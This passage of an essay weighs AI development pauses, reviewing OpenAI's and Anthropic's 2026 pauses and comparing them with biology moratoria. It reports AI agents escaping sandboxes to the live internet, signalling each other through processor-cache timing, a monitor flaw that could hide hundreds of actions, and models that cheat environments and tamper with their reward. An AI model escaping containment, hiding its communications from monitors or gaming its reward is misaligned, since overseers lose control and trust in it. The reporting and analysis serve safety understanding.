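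By the summer of 2026 the laboratories had AI agents, and it became clear how much preparation was missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense in the evaluations that went wrong. Engineers could have known without a frontier model that one layer was too few. Six months of work on shared protocols in 2023 might have fixed that, or it might have produced chatbot protocols that were obsolete by the time agents arrived.

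### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

After their models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only some of their work. Most of the stopped work had resumed by December.

| What the company held back | When | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
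| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed with stronger containment |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | An example of a held-back model in a post of 18 November |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Summer | Resumed by 31 August |
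| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Most resumed by 31 August, some still paused then |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | From November | On hold until at least January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wanted to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It had focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous, so some training and other runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. It was also unsure whether its next model, Astra, could carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

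By 1 September OpenAI had found that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In response, OpenAI decided to strengthen the safeguards and restrict the most advanced cyber abilities at first to a small group of testers, but still to release the model. It based this decision partly on simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. The previous model attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

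The simulations are encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI designed and ran them and a model that detected the trap would also have scored zero. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total figure. It did estimate that the new monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

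OpenAI had spent much of August hardening its systems, and had built a stored copy of the web for its models to use in training instead of the live internet. In September a research model got out through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company paused frontier training again, for 11 days, and had teams of its most capable models look for ways out. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that they also found a way to send each other messages by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

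Because of this pause, OpenAI now reserves computing power for continuous attacks of this kind on its own defences and uses the results to help decide whether training may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

The 11 days were productive because OpenAI already had powerful systems to study and use. That fits Bostrom's expectation that researchers learn fastest once the system exists, and Amodei's view that they can learn a lot from current models. But OpenAI could have searched for flaws without stopping its training. The pause kept the company from training a frontier model behind defences it was still repairing, and perhaps gave staff a reason to hurry.

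It is hard to check how complete the repairs are. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

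OpenAI went further and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The argument for waiting depends on developers doing what OpenAI did here, giving up a product, at least for a while, after learning something unwelcome before release. But an earlier version of Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost less by holding back the next one than it would have if it had had nothing to sell.

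### What Anthropic found, and what it missed

Anthropic's most instructive pause began in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. By then it was building environments faster than its staff could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others set tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. Anthropic reports that it flagged more than 10 per cent of its production environments during the freeze and reinstated them only after fixing them.

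Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a good way to end a pause because it depends on results instead of a date, although Anthropic judged the results itself.

The company later tested whether the flawed environments mattered. It trained a model on 80 of them and put it through simulated cyber tasks. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. This is some evidence that researchers can learn while waiting to build more powerful systems, since they learned something about the causes of misalignment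 without building one.

But the spring effort did not prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic concedes that it had overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside companies ran, and that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about training environments as false alarms. In a later assessment, it adds that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A month of careful work can find many faults yet reveal little about areas that nobody checked. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, such as a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

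In August, Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments while it built a monitor that stops a model trying to break out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, in the same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. These positions are compatible because Anthropic had suspended only parts of its training, but they show that readers can tell little from the word "pause" about what a company has stopped.

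The delay that began in November is different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pretraining would not start before January, so it is too early to say what the company will learn from the delay.

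techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That makes it more likely that the delay is real. The blog also notes that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn and that its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise shows little about what investors thought of the delay.

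### From weeks to decades

These pauses were much shorter than the ones MIRI and Lifland want, and did correspondingly little harm. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause amounts to a delay of only two or three days. About 425,000 people die worldwide in two and a half days. Even if a successful launch would have saved all of them, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts launch risk by more than 0.005 percentage points, or about one chance in 19,000. Better security might well do that, though nobody can measure such a small change. By the same calculation, a 20-year pause would have to cut launch risk by more than 15 percentage points, and past pauses give us no reason to expect a cut that large or to rule it out.

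In 2026 the laboratories learned mostly about containment, where progress is easy to recognise because an engineer can test a sandbox by trying to break out of it. The purpose of a decades-long pause would be to learn whether a far more capable system has aims we can live with, and there is no comparable test for that. The gain-of-function pause, after which experts still disagreed widely, is the better guide to such a question.

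Short pauses also provide little evidence of how fast people would keep learning during a longer one. Anthropic's freeze and OpenAI's 11-day pause dealt with faults that people could find quickly once they looked. Such quick results would be expected if safety research made a burst of early progress, as Bostrom describes, but also if it kept up the same pace for years. It would take a longer pause to find out which is true.

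The laboratories also did not have to get rivals to pause. Each stopped on its own and only for weeks, so a competitor gained little by continuing. The biologists of 1974 paused for longer, but few of them stood to lose much money, and Kelsey needed nobody else's cooperation. None of these cases shows whether companies worth a trillion dollars, or the governments that rely on them, would maintain a 20-year pause.

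The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses are weak evidence that pauses reliably end, since they are famous partly because the work resumed. The European Union authorised no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, though it never formally adopted a moratorium. Approvals then restarted, but two decades later European farmers were still growing only one such crop, a type of maize.
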